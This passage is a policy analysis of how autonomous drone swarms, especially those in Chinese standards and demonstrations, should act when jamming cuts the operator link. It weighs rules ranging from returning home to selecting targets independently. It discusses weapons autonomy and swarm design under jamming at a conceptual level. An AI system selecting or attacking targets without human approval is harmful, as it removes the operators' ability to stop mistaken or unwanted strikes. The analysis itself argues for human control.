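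The middle column is the most awkward case for the officer. Under the third rule, the attack depends on whether one short message got through, and the officer may never find out whether it did. Drone 3 could send a receipt, but that can get lost too. If drone 3 has to wait for the officer to confirm the receipt, the confirmation can also get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no number of confirmations solves it.

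The uncertainty matters because the officer's other decisions depend on whether drone 3 is attacking. If the officer wrongly assumes that it is, the truck may survive and guide missiles at the next wave of aircraft. If the officer wrongly assumes that it isn't and sends soldiers to capture the truck, drone 3 may arrive when they do.

In the last column, the third and fourth rules both lead to an attack on the same truck. A demonstration in which testers cut the link after approval therefore can't show whether a swarm would select targets on its own. To find that out, testers would have to cut the link before approval and leave an unapproved target in view.

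A designer can also combine the rules. The drones might observe for ten minutes and then go home, or attack approved buildings but only watch vehicles, because an approved vehicle can drive away and a civilian one, such as a bus, can take its place.

### The standard T/CICC 02002-2025

T/CICC 02002-2025, the overall-architecture standard that CICC issued in September 2025, is the most detailed public Chinese text on what a disconnected drone should be able to do. It also covers uncrewed vehicles and boats. It is a voluntary standard, not a PLA regulation.

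Eleven organizations drafted the document, and none is a PLA unit. Southeast University in Nanjing is listed first. The others are five more universities (Hefei University of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Northwestern Polytechnical University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology), an artificial intelligence institute in Hangzhou and four companies, including the drone maker Zhuhai Ziyan.

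Under the standard's autonomy requirements, a node that drops out of the network must be able to carry out "preset tasks" by itself, using its local knowledge base and its own sensor data. This is compatible with all four rules, because a preset task can be flying home or searching the valley and attacking any radar truck.

Other clauses require the drones, as a group, to support a degraded form of cooperation when communications fail partly or intermittently, based on local information, preset rules or negotiation among themselves. The drones must also synchronize quickly once communications return. A separate reliability clause requires each system to switch automatically to a predefined degraded mode so that "basic tasks" can continue. The standard doesn't define basic tasks, so a designer could include or exclude strikes.

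The standard combines central optimization of the whole plan with autonomous decisions by individual drones. A command center manages the overall mission. If the drones lose contact with the center, they presumably keep making their own decisions, but the standard doesn't specify which decisions are theirs and which are the center's.

This matters most for target selection. The standard's decision layer includes a function that screens "target objects" and ranks them by their value, the situation and the system's abilities. The word translated as "target", *mubiao*, could also mean a goal or an object of interest, as it could in the PLA's procurement requests. If it does mean a target here, a drone with its own copy of the function could produce a new target list after losing contact, while a drone that depended on the center's copy would have only the old list.

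The standard also provides for a terminal where operators can monitor the system, give commands and intervene. This makes human control possible while the link works, but the standard does not require anyone to use the terminal before a strike. It refers to enemies and the battlefield but never to weapons, and it has no rule on strike approval, either before or after the link is lost.

Its performance measures include how quickly the system replans and how long the network takes to recover, but they too omit how often a machine acts without permission. A swarm could score well on all of them and still attack a truck without an officer's approval.

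As with the research papers, this omission is weak evidence about Chinese practice, and a company could add an approval check for a military customer without violating the standard. The standard does show that its drafters expected disconnected machines to keep working.

### What NUDT claimed in January 2026

On January 20, 2026, CCTV showed NUDT's test with more than 200 drones, according to *PLA Watch*, a newsletter on the Chinese military (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). The jamming claim that Rediff relayed comes from Xiang Xiaojia, an NUDT researcher whom CCTV interviewed.

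Xiang said the team had developed an anti-jamming algorithm and tested it under electromagnetic interference, and that the drones could still plan their own flight paths and search an area together. These are flight and coordination abilities. In the reported quotations, Xiang did not claim that jammed drones could choose or attack targets.

CCTV described the drones as able to switch between reconnaissance, distraction and strike, but switching to a strike role might still require an order from the ground. The description therefore doesn't establish that the swarm would keep attacking under jamming. The footage also showed researchers watching the drones' live status on a screen, so at least some data was reaching the ground in that scene.

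It is also unclear which signals the team jammed. A jammer can block the ground link, the radios between drones or satellite navigation. Drones that lose only the ground link can still negotiate with one another. If the radios between them are jammed, they can't negotiate, but each could still search a strip assigned beforehand. If they lose satellite navigation, they may keep communicating but search the wrong place.

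Tom's Hardware went further, writing in its headline that the drones could cooperate "even after losing communication with operator". This is a plausible reading of Xiang's remarks, but interference can weaken a link without cutting it. DroneXL wrote that the test almost certainly took place under controlled conditions, and pointed out that no person could take control of 200 flight paths if the automation failed.

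A search without a ground link also has limited value if the drones can't report what they find. They can bring pictures back, but a radar truck may have moved by then. This gives commanders a reason to let the drones attack the targets they find, and a designer who starts with the second rule may come under pressure to adopt the fourth.

### What CETC said about operating with no signal

The Foreign Policy Research Institute reported in English that CETC's drones can already complete a mission "even with zero signal." The claim almost certainly comes from Zhang Wei, the CETC engineer who spoke during the Atlas demonstration, but he claimed less in Chinese.

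In the text of a March 2026 program on CCTV's military channel, Zhang lists three things a swarm needs. The first is "interaction without communication". He says the goal is for each drone to understand its companions' intentions, so that they know how to finish the task together even with no signal. The second is navigation without satellites, which he describes as something to develop. The third is full autonomy on a large scale, with drones, ground vehicles and boats working together without human control.

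The statement is poor evidence that Atlas can already finish a mission without a signal, and it gives little reason to doubt that the command vehicle assigns the targets. Its third item might describe an existing ability, because only the first contains the Chinese word for "goal". But the third item ends a list of aims, and the Atlas test did not show drones working with boats.

Zhang's first goal is also harder than surviving the loss of the ground link. Drones that lose only that link can still send one another bids. With no signal at all, drone 3 would have to see drone 4 turn toward the left-hand truck, infer that drone 4 would attack that truck, and take the right-hand one. If both turned left at the same moment, they would need a rule for which gives way.

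Zhang called the final stage one in which the machines "have the final say" (*ziji shuole suan*). He used the phrase to explain operation without human control, so it probably means that nobody has to steer the drones. Taken literally, it would give them every power over a target. He didn't mention who would approve a strike.

In the CCTV program, Zhang pointed out a group circling in reserve and said its members could fill in when an enemy destroyed other drones or the tasks changed. CCTV did not say whether the command vehicle has to send them or the other drones can call them in. If the vehicle has to send them, they will keep circling after the link fails; otherwise, the swarm can continue without the vehicle.

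### Continuing to hunt a target

According to DroneXL (2026), a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University published a method in May 2026 that lets drones in a simulation keep chasing a target after they have lost both communications and sight of it. The software represents the battlefield as a network that links a radar site, for example, to the surrounding terrain and to the jammers that protect it. It infers where the target has gone from these links and the target's recent movements.

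The team reported a 100 percent kill rate in its simulations. DroneXL gave this figure little weight because it depends on the simulator as much as on the method, and because real sensors, weather and deception would probably lower it.

If an officer approved the target before the link failed, this method seems to follow the third rule. But the longer the target is out of sight, the closer the method gets to the fourth. After half a minute behind a forest, a truck moving at 10 meters per second can be anywhere within 300 meters of where it was last seen. If two similar trucks come out on the other side, the software has to determine which one the officer approved. If it picks the wrong one, it has in effect selected a new target, although the drone's records would show an attack on the approved one.

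A cautious designer could make the approval lapse if the software loses track of the target for more than ten seconds. This would protect the second truck but let the first escape by driving into the trees.

### When part of the link survives

The link often fails only partly. If one of 20 drones can still reach the ground, it can relay orders to the other 19, so the officer keeps formal control over all of them but may lose the information needed to use that control well. Over a surviving link of 10 kilobits per second, a 100-byte approval to attack takes less than a tenth of a second to send, while a 50-kilobyte picture of the target takes 40 seconds.

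The link can also fail in one direction. Jamming overwhelms a receiver, so a jammer near the drones may block the officer's orders while the drones' video still reaches the ground. The officer could then watch a bus pull up beside the truck and have no way to stop the attack. If the jammer is near the ground station, the officer can still send orders but can't see what the drones see. The drones would detect the first failure because heartbeats would stop arriving, but they wouldn't detect the second unless the station signaled that it was no longer receiving their data.

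*Interference management for UAV swarms* lists several ways to keep part of a link working: the smallest drones can switch to another link, larger multirotors can use relay networks, and large long-endurance aircraft can use redundant links. It also lists authentication, which lets a drone check that an order is genuine. This prevents a captured relay drone from forging an approval, but the relay can still withhold a cancellation.

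In a PLA air force exercise that People's Daily Online (2026) reported in September, cadets practiced a simple recovery from jamming. They were using several small drones to defend a radar site when jamming filled one drone's picture with static. The cadets switched to another frequency, and the drone's software then marked the positions of three groups of intruders. Later, a drone found an enemy command vehicle, and a commander ordered a simulated strike.

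In this case people restored the link and a person gave the order. Both happened within a sequence that, according to the exercise's director, took tens of seconds from detection to damage assessment. A separate unit carried out the strike, so no one had to authorize the drones to attack. The report doesn't describe what the drones would have done if the new frequency had also failed.

### Losing the leader and the link together

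One missile can destroy both the leader and the ground link if the leader carries the swarm's only long-range radio. The followers can elect a new leader, but without the link, no officer can confirm the new leader's orders or replace a missing target list.

If the followers also carry long-range radios, the leader's successor should try to contact the ground before the swarm applies its rule for lost contact. Otherwise, losing the leader could by itself trigger the fourth rule, and the drones would start selecting targets even though the officer on the ground might still be reachable.

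A swarm that has lost its leader can follow some of the rules more easily than others. Each drone can return home on its own. To attack approved targets, the surviving drones need copies of the approvals and a way to avoid sending two drones after the same truck. To select new targets, they also need a working sensor, which may have been lost with the leader.

Heavy losses make this worse. If the survivors are not a majority of the drones on the membership list, they cannot elect a leader. Without the ground link, no officer can send them a shorter list, so they have to stay leaderless or drop the majority rule.

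### When contact returns

Restored contact can be dangerous because the drones may hold orders that the officer has since replaced. Suppose order 14 approves an attack on the truck, order 15 cancels the attack, and order 16 sends the swarm to search the next valley. Drone 3 loses contact after receiving order 14. When the link returns, order 16 arrives first, followed by an old copy of order 14 from another drone.

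If drone 3 follows the order that arrived last, it will attack the truck. If it follows the highest-numbered order, it will go to the next valley. It can also detect that order 15 is missing and hold its fire until it has requested that order. Order 15 might have been a change of radio frequency, but the drone can't determine that without receiving it.

Numbering orders is not enough if command has been transferred. A headquarters that took over while the ground station was silent might be on its own order 3 when the station comes back and repeats its order 14, and drones that compare only order numbers would then obey the station. Raft's numbered terms could solve this, because each transfer of command starts a higher term and any order from a later term overrides every order from an earlier one.

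The officer's information may be out of date too. While the link was down, drone 4 may have used its warhead and drone 6 may have taken over its task, so the officer could order drone 4 to attack without knowing this. It would therefore make sense for the drones to accept cancellations immediately but accept new attack orders only after they have reported what they did. CICC's standard requires quick synchronization after an interruption but doesn't establish which order prevails.

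### Continuing under jamming or keeping the power to stop

The main argument for letting a swarm continue is that jamming would otherwise be an easy defense. If 96 drones turn back whenever they lose contact, an enemy can stop them without shooting any down. DroneXL writes that Russian jamming initially neutralized 90 percent of Ukraine's drones. A swarm that goes home may also lead the enemy to its launch vehicles.

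The case for letting a swarm continue without its ground link is strong for flight and navigation, where mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for attacks, because operators who have lost contact cannot correct a mistake. Suppose recognition software identifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly, and a disconnected swarm attacks 40 of them. On average it will hit two wrong ones, and if the errors are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that it will hit at least one. But the errors may well be correlated, since all the drones probably run the same software. If it misidentifies one model of delivery van as a radar truck, it will tend to repeat the error with every such van in the area. An officer with a working link could stop the attacks after the first van.

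Operators may also need to stop the swarm when its software is working perfectly. Two governments may agree to a ceasefire at 10:05, or friendly soldiers may capture the truck. If the drones are allowed to select new targets after losing contact, an enemy jammer, or a friendly one on the wrong frequency, can also put the swarm in its least controllable state.

The third rule is often a reasonable compromise. Against a fixed radar station, it keeps most of the benefit of continuing, because the target will still be there and an officer has already examined it. It works less well against vehicles, because they move and civilians may be near them a minute later. The fourth rule is hardest to defend in a town and easiest far out at sea, where a warship has few civilians around it.

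Giving the approval an expiry time would help here too, as it would after the loss of a crewed command aircraft. Drone 3 needs four minutes to reach the truck, so a five-minute approval would let it complete the attack despite jamming. If fog forced the drone to circle for an hour, the approval would lapse long before it attacked. The officer would still be unable to call off the attack if a bus arrived in the fourth minute.
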